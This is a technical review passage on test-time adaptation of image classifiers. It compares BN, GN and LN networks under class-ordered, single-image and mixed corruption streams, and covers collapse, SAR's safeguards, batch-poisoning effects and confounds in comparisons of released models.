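Tent minimizes the entropy of a network's predictions, based on the observation that confident predictions are more often correct. This objective is flawed because a network can reach the minimum entropy of zero by assigning every image to the same class with full certainty.

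EATA, a later method, reduces this risk by training only on images with low-entropy predictions. It also needs about 2,000 clean images in advance to identify the parameters that matter for such images, and it penalizes changes to those parameters.

### BN, GN and LN networks in the same streams

Niu and colleagues applied Tent to a ResNet-50 with BN, a ResNet-50 with GN and a vision transformer with LN (ViT-Base). They also tested test-time training (TTT), which needs a network already trained on an additional task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. At test time, TTT trains the network on that task with 20 altered copies of each image.

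They varied one condition at a time:

- **Batch size.** They used batches of 1 to 64 images with Gaussian noise. Tent's accuracy on the BN network fell severely below eight images. The transformer was stable at severities 3 and 5, and the GN network at severity 3. At severity 5, Tent made the GN network worse than no adaptation.
- **Mixture.** They compared accuracy on all 15 corruptions mixed together with the average from adapting to each one separately. For the BN network, mixing lowered accuracy at every severity shown. Tent on the transformer at severity 3 and TTT on the GN network kept about the same accuracy.
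- **Class imbalance.** They built a stream of 1,000 steps with 100 images each, in which one class is more likely than the others at each step. With an imbalance ratio of 1,000, for example, about half the images in a step belong to one class. Tent on the BN network lost accuracy steeply as the ratio rose, while the GN network and the transformer could remain stable.

TTT worked on the BN network even with one image at a time, because the altered copies of each image form a batch. On the transformer, its results varied widely between runs with different image orders.

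The table shows accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions, for the most extreme version of each stream, which gives the clearest comparison. In the class-ordered stream, images of the same class arrive together, so a batch of 64 holds one or two classes.

| Network | Method | Class-ordered | One image per batch | Corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
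| | Tent | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| | EATA | 0.9 | 0.1 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-50, GN | None | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | Tent | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| | EATA | 31.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| ViT-Base, LN | None | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| | Tent | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| | EATA | 49.9 | 46.6 | 55.7 |

The three networks come from public model collections. They were trained differently, and the transformer also has a different architecture, so normalization isn't the only cause of the differences in their unadapted accuracy. Comparing each network with its own unadapted version avoids most of this problem.

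Tent reduces the BN network's accuracy to almost zero in all three streams. Hu and colleagues measured about 37% accuracy (62.7% error) for Tent on ImageNet-C with batches of 64. The order of the images can therefore determine whether Tent roughly doubles a network's accuracy or makes nearly all its answers wrong.

EATA improves the BN network on mixed corruptions even though the batch statistics describe several corruptions at once, raising accuracy from 18.0% to 26.8% at severity 5 and from 39.7% to 52.6% at severity 3. Carefully choosing the training images can evidently make up for some of the error in mixed statistics. The GN network without any adaptation is still more accurate, with 30.6% at severity 5 and 54.0% at severity 3. Neither Tent nor EATA works on the BN network when the classes are ordered or each batch has one image.

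Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026), in *Adapting Without Gradients*, found that they had unknowingly used class-ordered test sets in an earlier analysis. In many batches, 97% to 100% of the images belonged to one class, and their adaptation method appeared to fail. After they shuffled the images, the failures on these sets disappeared.

### Collapse to a single class

GN and LN compute their statistics within each image, so the makeup of the test stream cannot bias those statistics. However, all images share the affine parameters of these layers, and Tent updates these parameters after every batch. A poor update therefore stays in the network and affects the predictions for every later image.

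In the stream study, the GN network assigned more and more images to one class, whatever they showed, as it adapted to Gaussian noise at severity 5. The size of the gradient rose suddenly and then fell to almost zero. At severity 3, the gradient's size stayed within a stable range and the network kept working.

The gradient of the entropy explains why a collapsed network doesn't recover. If $z_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before the scores become probabilities, then

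$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_c} = -p_c\,(\ln p_c + E).$$

When one class has a probability close to 1, the entropy is close to 0 and so is this gradient for every class, so the gradient does little to move the network away from that prediction.

The same formula may explain how the collapse starts. A gradient step on the scores raises $z_c$ whenever $p_c$ exceeds $e^{-E}$. For a very uncertain prediction with an entropy of 5, this threshold is 0.7%, so the step raises the score of even a class with a probability of 1%. If heavy noise makes the network slightly favour the same class in many images, these updates can add up. This also fits the difference between severities 3 and 5, since predictions on less corrupted images are more often right.

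Averages over the 15 corruptions hide this all-or-nothing behaviour. In the class-ordered stream, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 47.4% to 69.3% on fog and from 44.5% to 69.4% on pixelation, but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise and from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost. The mixed stream is especially risky because it contains 750,000 images, and an early collapse spoils the predictions for all later images.

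*Adapt in the Wild*, the 2025 extension of this study, measures what happens in the last layer before the classifier. The extension tracks two quantities during adaptation. Redundancy measures how strongly the features (the activations passed to the classifier) correlate with each other. Inequity measures whether the network favours certain classes. To compute it, the method averages the features of all images in a batch, classifies this average, and subtracts the entropy of the result from its maximum:

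$$I = \ln K + \sum_{c=1}^{K} p'_c \ln p'_c,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p'$ are the predicted probabilities for the average. An average over many classes should resemble none of them, which gives even probabilities and $I=0$. If the network assigns the average to one class with certainty, $I$ reaches $\ln K$.

In the GN network under Gaussian noise, inequity and redundancy were both higher at severity 5 than at severity 3 before adaptation started. Inequity grew at an increasing rate early in adaptation, while redundancy stayed level until it jumped as the network collapsed. Inequity might therefore serve as an early warning of collapse, but it may be less reliable in a class-ordered stream, where the average of a batch should resemble one class even in a healthy network.

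### SAR: filter, flat minimum and reset

Niu and colleagues designed SAR to prevent collapse in GN and LN networks. Like Tent, it minimizes entropy by changing the affine parameters, but it adds three safeguards.

The filter skips images whose entropy exceeds 0.4 times the maximum, to avoid very large gradients. For 1,000 classes the threshold is $0.4\ln 1000 \approx 2.76$, the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over about 16 classes. A threshold on the gradients would have to change with the network and the corruption, while the entropy for $K$ classes always lies between 0 and $\ln K$. Limiting the size of the gradients (clipping) also worked poorly in their tests on shot noise. Tight limits allowed hardly any gain, and loose ones did not prevent collapse.

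Some images with low entropy still produce large gradients. SAR therefore looks for a flat minimum, a region of parameter values in which the entropy stays low after a small change. It minimizes the worst entropy within a distance $\rho = 0.05$ of the current parameters,

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} E(x;\theta+\epsilon),$$

and approximates this with two gradient computations:

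1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the entropy and move the parameters temporarily by $\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$, the direction in which entropy rises fastest.
2. Compute the gradient again at that point, return to the original parameters, and apply the second gradient there.

SAR handles the remaining failures with a reset. It keeps a moving average of the entropy and restores the original affine parameters if this average becomes too small, because a collapsed network's predictions have almost no entropy.

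The next table adds the safeguards one by one in the class-ordered stream at severity 5. Values are accuracies in per cent.

| Safeguards | ResNet-50, GN | ViT-Base, LN |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization alone | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| With filter | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| With filter and flat minimum | 37.0 | 54.5 |
| With filter, flat minimum and reset | 37.0 | 58.2 |

The reset affects accuracy only for the transformer, and almost all of the gain comes from snow and frost, where accuracy rises from about 20% to nearly 50%. According to *Adapt in the Wild*, SAR triggered the reset only three times in all the experiments.

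SAR takes little more time than Tent because it trains only on the images that pass its filter, which were 12,710 of 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise. Tent took 110 seconds to process the 50,000 images and SAR took 115 on the same graphics processor. MEMO took 55,980 seconds because it adapts the network to many altered copies of each image. It then discards the changes to the network, so its accuracy is almost the same in every stream, but it gains less than one point on the GN network.

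SAR is more stable than Tent, but it can still reduce accuracy. In the class-ordered stream, it raises the GN network's average accuracy from 30.6% to 37.2% but lowers accuracy on 4 of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy falls from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic distortion and from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow.

*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR to SAR², which also penalizes redundancy and inequity. To make these penalties work with single images and ordered classes, SAR² keeps an average feature vector for each class from earlier images and computes both penalties on these averages, so classes missing from the current batch still contribute.

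| Network and method | Class-ordered | One image per batch | Corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, GN, SAR | 37.2 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| ResNet-50, GN, SAR² | 51.7 | 53.8 | 43.3 |
| ViT-Base, LN, SAR | 58.0 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| ViT-Base, LN, SAR² | 64.6 | 67.4 | 61.2 |

SAR²'s gains are large, but its learning rates are also four to five times as high as SAR's, so the penalties may not be the only cause. In the longest test, the GN network adapts to one class-ordered corruption after another without being reset to its original parameters. SAR's average accuracy in this test was 27.4%, lower than with no adaptation, while SAR²'s was 49.3%.

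### Keeping BN when the classes arrive in order

Most convolutional networks in use have BN layers, and retraining them with GN isn't always possible. Several methods therefore keep BN and change where its statistics come from.

NOTE (2022) combines two measures. The first normalizes each image separately, starting from the frozen statistics and correcting them only if the image differs from them by more than chance would explain. For the mean of a channel, let $d$ be the difference between the image's own mean and the stored mean $\mu_s$. The layer uses

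$$\mu = \mu_s + \operatorname{sign}(d)\,\max\!\left(|d| - k\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{HW}},\; 0\right),$$

and treats the variance in a similar way. The fraction is the standard error of a mean over $HW$ independent positions, and $k$ sets the tolerance. With $\sigma_s = 1$ and $k=4$, the tolerance is 0.07 in a channel of 56 by 56 positions and 0.57 in one of 7 by 7. Shallow layers therefore adapt almost fully, while deep layers mostly keep their frozen statistics. This matches the earlier finding that recalibrating the deep layers causes most of the harm when classes are missing.

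NOTE also keeps a small memory of test images. When the memory is full, a new image tends to replace one from the most common predicted class, which keeps the classes roughly balanced even if the stream is not. NOTE then updates the stored statistics and the affine parameters from the memory. The balance depends on the accuracy of the predictions, which corruption reduces.

RoTTA combines a memory with slowly changing statistics, and its error depends little on batch size. In *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2025) measured its error on CIFAR-10-C with a Wide ResNet-28 at batch sizes of 2, 4 and 16 images, and it was 21.6% at each size. The unadapted network's error was 43.5%, and Tent's was 82.6%, 51.4% and 23.1% respectively. The slow changes also limit how much RoTTA improves on the unadapted network. On a ResNeXt with an unadapted error of 18.0%, RoTTA reached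 only 17.7%, while a simple BN baseline reached 12.8% with 16 images.

ROID instead corrects the predictions. It assumes that the classes are equally common overall and adjusts the class probabilities to compensate for imbalance. This assumption suits ImageNet-C, where every class has the same number of images, but a hospital or factory can't rely on it.

### Adapting a separate layer

Kim and colleagues leave the network's own parameters unchanged and train small additional layers, called Buffer layers. Each Buffer layer consists of a 1×1 and a 3×3 convolution. The network multiplies their output by a learned factor and adds it to its existing activations. Any adaptation method can train these layers instead of the affine parameters.

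On CIFAR-10-C, training Buffer layers instead of affine parameters reduced Tent's error from 82.6% to 37.1% with batches of two images, and from 23.1% to 20.3% with batches of 16. When the 15 corruptions followed one another without a reset, Tent's average error was 86.9% with affine parameters and 29.2% with Buffer layers. With batches of four images, the error was 29.4% with a Buffer layer early in the network and 64.6% with one late in the network. Front layers also gave most of the gain from recalibration on this dataset.

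The results on ImageNet-C are much weaker. The table gives the error of Tent in per cent.

| Network | Trained parameters | 2 images | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN (82.0 unadapted) | Affine | 96.3 | 78.9 | 63.6 |
| | Buffer | 93.1 | 81.1 | 71.0 |
| | Both | 96.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 |
| ResNetV2-50, GN (72.8 unadapted) | Affine | 94.5 | 85.6 | 72.8 |
| | Buffer | 94.2 | 85.4 | 72.2 |
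| | Both | 94.6 | 85.5 | 72.3 |

With two images per batch, every variant is worse than no adaptation. This is unsurprising for the BN network if its layers still normalize with the batch's statistics, because two images give very poor estimates. The GN results are harder to explain. GN does not use batch statistics, so the network's error should stay near 72.8% unless the updates do harm. Yet all six adaptation methods in the comparison have errors between 94% and 98% at this batch size, even SAR, which improved a GN network with single images in the study by Niu and colleagues. Perhaps the learning rates were too high for so many small steps. Until someone resolves this conflict, the GN rows are weak evidence on whether Buffer layers help such networks.

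### Images that belong to none of the known classes

A real stream can also contain objects the classifier never learned, and adaptation then trains on images for which every class it can predict is wrong. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, mixed ImageNet-C with corrupted images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the 1,000 classes. They ran SAR on three networks without resetting it between corruptions.

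The table gives accuracy on the known classes and the AUROC, both in per cent. The AUROC is the probability that a random image from a known class receives higher confidence than a random image from an unknown class, so 50% is chance level.

| Network | Accuracy, 25% unknown | 50% unknown | 75% unknown | AUROC, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | 29.6 | 26.3 | 18.4 | 41–44 |
| ResNet-50, GN | 35.3 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 51–53 |
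| ViT-B/16, LN | 54.4 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 69–71 |

The BN network loses 11 points as the share of unknown images rises, the GN network loses 7, and the LN transformer loses nothing. Unknown images harm the BN network by changing both its statistics and its affine parameters. Li and Shelhamer call LN the most stable in their analysis but GN the most stable in their conclusion, and their figures support LN. The transformer also differs in architecture and starts with much higher accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that LN caused its lead.

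In another test, one, two or three batches of only unknown images came between batches of known images. The GN network's accuracy was 31.4% in all three cases, while the BN network's ranged from 13.9% to 21.4%.

With BN and GN, confidence was almost useless for telling known classes from unknown ones, even when accuracy on the known classes was high, so users can't rely on SAR to reject unfamiliar objects.

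### Adaptation code that finds nothing to adapt

Comparisons between BN and LN networks can also fail because of how the adaptation code selects parameters. The standard Tent and EATA code that Khazem and Mohamed Serouis evaluated trains only the affine parameters of BN layers. An LN network has no BN layers, so the code trains nothing and the "adapted" network is identical to the original.

Their results on corrupted images show the effect. The table gives the accuracy of two BN networks and four LN networks in per cent, averaged over 19 corruptions and five severities.

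| Method | CIFAR-10-C, BN | CIFAR-10-C, LN | CIFAR-100-C, BN | CIFAR-100-C, LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 86.7 | 48.4 | 65.1 |
| Tent | 85.7 | 86.7 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| EATA | 85.8 | 86.7 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| SAR | 85.7 | 87.3 | 62.9 | 66.1 |

A reader who doesn't know this could conclude from the LN columns that entropy minimization neither helps nor harms networks with LN. SAR's code does include LN layers, and SAR changes the result.

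Tent can adapt LN networks if the code collects the right parameters. In the stream study it either raised the transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to 47.3% or lowered it to 16.5%, so adaptation was active in those rows. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis checked only their own configurations, and it is unknown how many other published tables contain rows where adaptation was inactive. An adapted score that equals the unadapted one in every column strongly suggests such a row. Conversely, if the code leaves the network in training mode, functions such as dropout, which switches off random activations, can change the predictions in a way that looks like adaptation.

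### Predictions that depend on other people's images

A recalibrated network's predictions depend on the whole batch, so two users can upload the same photograph and receive different answers. Errors are also hard to reproduce unless someone has stored the batch.

Someone who can place an image in the batch can exploit this. Suppose the other images in a batch of $n$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in some channel, and one hostile image has activations of $\mu + h\sigma$ at every position. The batch then has mean and variance

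$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{h\sigma}{n}, \qquad \sigma'^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\left(1+\frac{h^2}{n}\right).$$

For $n=8$ and $h=4$, the mean rises by half a standard deviation and the standard deviation grows by 62%. A benign image with an activation one standard deviation above the original mean then gets a normalized value of 0.31 instead of 1. In a batch of 64, the same attacker's image lowers this value only to 0.85, but eight such images lower it to 0.31, because the effect depends on the share of the batch that the attacker controls.

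The calculation covers only one channel and a crude disturbance. An attacker who knows the network could choose pixels that disturb many channels in the directions that change a particular victim's label. The victim's own image is unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

Blending the frozen statistics with those of the test batch reduces the influence of the other images in the batch. With $N=16$ and $n=8$, the test batch has a third of the weight, and the activation in the example gets a value of 0.67. Single-image estimators remove this influence completely if they keep no memory of earlier images.

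GN and LN prevent one user's images from affecting another's predictions through batch statistics. But if Tent or SAR trains the affine parameters of these layers on a shared stream, an attacker's images can still change the parameters applied to later users' images. SAR's entropy filter doesn't stop an attacker who submits images that the network classifies confidently. Resetting the parameters after every image, as MEMO does, would stop this attacker but take many times as much computation.

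## Comparisons of published models that differ in more than normalization

Before any adaptation, the GN network and the LN transformer in the stream study of Niu and colleagues had errors 12 to 13 percentage points lower than the BN network. Gaps like these look like a ranking of normalization layers, but the makers of released networks choose more than the layer. They also choose the architecture, the size, the training images and the training recipe, which includes the alterations of the training images and the length of training. If these choices act roughly independently, the gap in error between networks A and B is a sum:

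$$E_A - E_B \approx \Delta_{\text{layer}} + \Delta_{\text{architecture}} + \Delta_{\text{size}} + \Delta_{\text{data}} + \Delta_{\text{recipe}}$$

Testing two released networks measures only the left side. Retraining one architecture with different normalization layers, as in the experiments described earlier, brings the last four terms close to zero, so it gives much better evidence of the layer's effect.

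### Errors of released networks without adaptation

Recent papers on test-time adaptation usually report each network's error before adaptation. *SPeaR* (Dip and Etemad, 2026) does so for a method that adds a few trainable scales and shifts to a frozen network. The table compares the ImageNet-C error, in per cent, of BN networks with that of GN or LN networks from the same paper.

| Measured by | Severity | BN network | GN or LN network | Gap | What else differs |
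|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 5 | ResNet-50: 82.0 | ResNetV2-50, GN: 72.8 | 9.2 | order of layers, recipe, possibly training images |
| Niu and colleagues | 5 | ResNet-50: 82.0 | ResNet-50, GN: 69.4 | 12.6 | recipe |
| Mehrbod and colleagues | 3 | ResNet-50: 58.4 | ResNet-50, GN: 44.3 | 14.1 | probably recipe |
| Niu and colleagues | 5 | ResNet-50: 82.0 | ViT-Base, LN: 70.1 | 11.9 | attention instead of convolution, size, recipe, possibly training images |
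| Dip and Etemad | 5 | ResNet-50: 80.8 | ViT-B/16, LN: 48.4 | 32.4 | attention instead of convolution, size, recipe, possibly training images |

Kim and colleagues' GN network comes from the Big Transfer project of 2020, which pretrained networks for reuse in other tasks. A ResNetV2 normalizes before each convolution rather than after it, as a ResNet-50 does. Kim and colleagues do not say which images the released weights were trained on.

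GN networks often also use weight standardization, which rescales each filter's weights to mean 0 and variance 1. Nado and colleagues used it in all their GN experiments because it commonly improves such networks. Even some retraining experiments therefore compare BN with GN plus weight standardization.

In the retraining experiments on ResNet-50, GN lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 3.4 to 3.8 percentage points compared with frozen BN. The gaps between released BN and GN networks are two and a half to four times as large, so most of each gap probably comes from something other than GN. The retraining figures cannot be subtracted from the gaps in the table because they average over all five severities.

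The table has no row for a network without normalization. Dip and Etemad test an NFNet, a convolutional network designed to train without normalization layers, but it also differs from ResNet-50 in its blocks, size and training recipe. The Fixup networks of Schneider and colleagues are still better evidence of how removing normalization affects robustness, because their architecture and most of their training settings match those of the BN networks.

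### How far the error moves when the layer stays the same

The two transformers in the table have the same architecture and the same kind of normalization, but their errors are 70.1% and 48.4%. This 21.7-point difference is larger than any gap between BN and GN in the table. It could come from the weights, since several versions of ViT-B/16 are in circulation, trained with different images and recipes. A mismatch in preparing the test images could also raise the error. Niu and colleagues measured about the same error for the transformer and the GN network. If the transformer's error had been the 48.4% that Dip and Etemad measured, it would have been 21 points lower than the GN network's.

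The error of the BN ResNet-50 also varies, though much less. At severity 5 it is 82.0% in two of the papers, 80.8% in the third, and 79.5% in the earlier single-image experiments of Khurana and colleagues. Schneider and colleagues mention that such differences may come from the image files. They used the official ImageNet-C files, which are compressed JPEGs, and cite a report that networks do worse on these than on images corrupted in memory.

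Converting a network between software libraries can also reduce its accuracy. When Schneider and colleagues converted three ResNets from TensorFlow to PyTorch, the accuracy of each on clean images fell by 0.7 points, even though the team turned off PyTorch's usual colour normalization and used the original code's resizing method.

The training recipe has a much larger effect than the normalization method. A BN ResNet-50 classifies 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly with standard training and 58.1% when trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. That 18.9-point gain is about five times GN's lead in the retraining experiments. A ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network that also uses BN, reaches 65.2% with the same two augmentations.

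Architecture and size also affect robustness to corruption. With standard training on ImageNet, a ResNeXt-101 with 88.8 million parameters has an mCE about 10 points lower than ResNet-50, which is less than a third of its size. Larger networks tend to have a lower mCE, but ResNet-152 does no better than the smaller ResNet-101. DenseNets do better than ResNets with a comparable or smaller number of parameters. Schneider and colleagues conclude that architecture alone significantly affects corruption robustness. All the networks in their comparison have BN or come from the same library of ImageNet-trained models.

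### Averages over a family of networks

Averaging several networks per layer type doesn't isolate the effect of normalization if the networks also differ consistently in other ways between layer types. The four unadapted LN networks of Khazem and Mohamed Serouis were on average 15 points more accurate than their two BN networks on CIFAR-10-C and 17 points more on CIFAR-100-C.

Results vary little within each group, with a standard deviation of about one point or less, but this does not show that the normalization layer causes the 15-point difference between the groups. The networks in each group have much more in common than their normalization. The BN group consists of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and the LN group consists of three vision transformers and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers.

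Differences in clean accuracy add to the uncertainty. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis included any network with at least 85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, or 55% on CIFAR-100. Networks with 85% and 98% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images would both qualify, and part of that 13-point gap would carry over to corrupted images.

### Recalibration after pretraining on very large datasets

The training images can change both a network's robustness and its response to recalibration. For example, recalibration did not help the ResNeXt-101 networks that first learned to predict the hashtags of Instagram photographs and then trained on ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks from SimCLRv2, a method that first trains a network without labels to recognize two altered versions of the same picture as a pair, and then fine-tunes it with labels.

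The table gives the mCE. In the ResNeXt names, "32x8d" means 32 groups of filters with a width of 8, and "32x48d" means 32 groups with a width of 48.

| Network (all with BN) | Training | Frozen | Recalibrated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | ImageNet | 66.6 | 56.7 | −9.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 | −0.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 45.7 | 47.3 | +1.6 |
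| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | −6.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.7 | 62.2 | −14.5 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLRv2 | 72.4 | 68.0 | −4.4 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 69.0 | 59.1 | −9.9 |
| ResNet-101 | SimCLRv2 | 66.6 | 65.1 | −1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 69.3 | 58.0 | −11.3 |
| ResNet-152 | SimCLRv2 | 63.7 | 64.2 | +0.5 |

Pretraining the 32x8d network on 3.5 billion Instagram images lowers its mCE by 14.9 points when both versions keep their frozen statistics. When both are recalibrated, the difference is only 5.1 points. So a batch of unlabelled corrupted images would also have provided about two thirds of the improvement seen with frozen statistics.

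SimCLRv2 networks beat the ordinary ResNets by 2.4 to 5.6 points with frozen statistics, but trail them by 5.8 to 6.2 points after recalibration. The software conversion may account for a little of this, since it lowered the SimCLRv2 networks' clean accuracy. SimCLRv2 pretrains on ImageNet, so a network can lose the gain from recalibration without pretraining on billions of extra images.

A network can also gain from recalibration when its mCE is already low. The ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix starts with a slightly better mCE than the largest Instagram network, but still improves by 6.5 points. Some networks trained on ImageNet alone gain little. Assemble-ResNet, a ResNet-50 that combines many published training and design improvements, gained only 1.5 points of accuracy, from 59.2% to 60.8% (the gain was computed before rounding).

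Nado and colleagues call their results with pretraining "mixed". Noisy Student, the network that did worse with recalibration, differs from an ordinary network in its training method as well as its data. One network labels the extra images, and a second learns from them with added noise, including alterations to the images.

### Two explanations for the missing gain

One explanation is that pretraining stabilises the activation statistics, so a corrupted image produces nearly the same means and variances as a clean one. Schneider and colleagues favour this explanation and write that large-scale pretraining can remove the shift in these statistics. Alternatively, the statistics may still shift, but the network has learned features robust enough to classify the image anyway.

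The suggestion of Nado and colleagues that Noisy Student's frozen statistics already cover corruption-like images is a variant of the stable-statistics explanation. There are two difficulties with it:

- Frozen statistics describe mainly the last training batches. With $\lambda = 0.9$ in the running average, all batches before the last 100 steps together keep $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of the weight. The Instagram networks finished their training on ImageNet, so their frozen statistics should describe ImageNet images, provided that the BN layers kept updating.
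- One mean and one variance per channel can't fit fog and noise at the same time. Statistics computed on foggy images alone should fit fog better than an average over millions of varied photographs.

So if pretraining does stabilize the statistics, it probably does so through the weights, by making the filters respond similarly to clean and corrupted images.

The table above compares a pretrained BN network with the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. Both explanations predict that recalibration will have little effect, so these results cannot distinguish between them, though other measurements could.

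| Measurement | Prediction if the statistics are stable | Prediction if the features are robust |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between clean and corrupted statistics | smaller | about the same |
| Added error per unit of distance | about the same | smaller |
| Added error after someone deliberately shifts the frozen statistics on clean images | about the same | smaller |

Schneider and colleagues measured the distance and the slope in an ordinary ResNet-50, and repeating this for the Instagram networks would be a direct test. The existing evidence slightly favors stable statistics. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix surely makes features more robust, but recalibration still gives a large gain after it, so robust features alone don't seem to make the shift harmless.

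The rise from 45.7 to 47.3 in the largest Instagram network supports the same conclusion. A network that tolerates wrong statistics should also tolerate slightly inaccurate new ones. But if its statistics are stable, recalibration has nothing to correct and only adds the small error that it also adds on clean images. A shortage of test images is unlikely to have caused the rise if Schneider and colleagues used thousands, as in their other tests of full recalibration, because the mCE of ResNet-50 changes by only about 0.2 points between 512 and 50,000 images.

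Both explanations may be partly right. After recalibration, the smaller Instagram network still leads its ImageNet-trained counterpart by 5.1 points, and stable means and variances can't explain the remaining gap.

### Choosing a model and judging a layer

A comparison of released models can help a user choose among them, because the user deploys the whole model and doesn't need to know which part makes it robust. Someone who must classify corrupted images one at a time has good reason to prefer Dip and Etemad's ViT-B/16 to their ResNet-50, if a model with 86 million parameters is practical. Adapting the ResNet-50 wouldn't change this, because its lowest error in their tests was 54.8%, with batches of 256 images, while the ViT-B/16 had an error of 48.4% without adaptation.

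Users should test the exact weights and image preparation they plan to use, because two transformers with the same name differ by 21.7 points. The choice of model also depends on how the images arrive. On single images, the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and the largest Instagram network are almost tied, at 44.5 and 45.7 mCE. With large batches that share one corruption, recalibration can lower the mCE of the DeepAugment and AugMix network to 38.0, while the Instagram network is best left as it is. Stability also matters when adapting a model on less orderly streams. *Adapt in the Wild* finds GN and LN networks more stable than BN networks, though they can still collapse.

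These comparisons can't support a claim about LN itself. Replacing BN with LN in a ResNet-50 would almost certainly yield less than the transformer's 32-point advantage. In Burns and Steinhardt's retraining experiments, LN did better than frozen BN on one corrupted dataset and worse on the other.

Comparing more published models would do little to isolate the effect of normalization, because vision transformers nearly always use LN and the standard ResNets use BN. ConvNeXt is a partial exception because it combines LN with convolution, but it also has a newer design and training recipe. Isolating the effect would require training a transformer or a ConvNeXt twice on the same images with the same recipe, once with LN and once with BN, and tuning both versions equally carefully.
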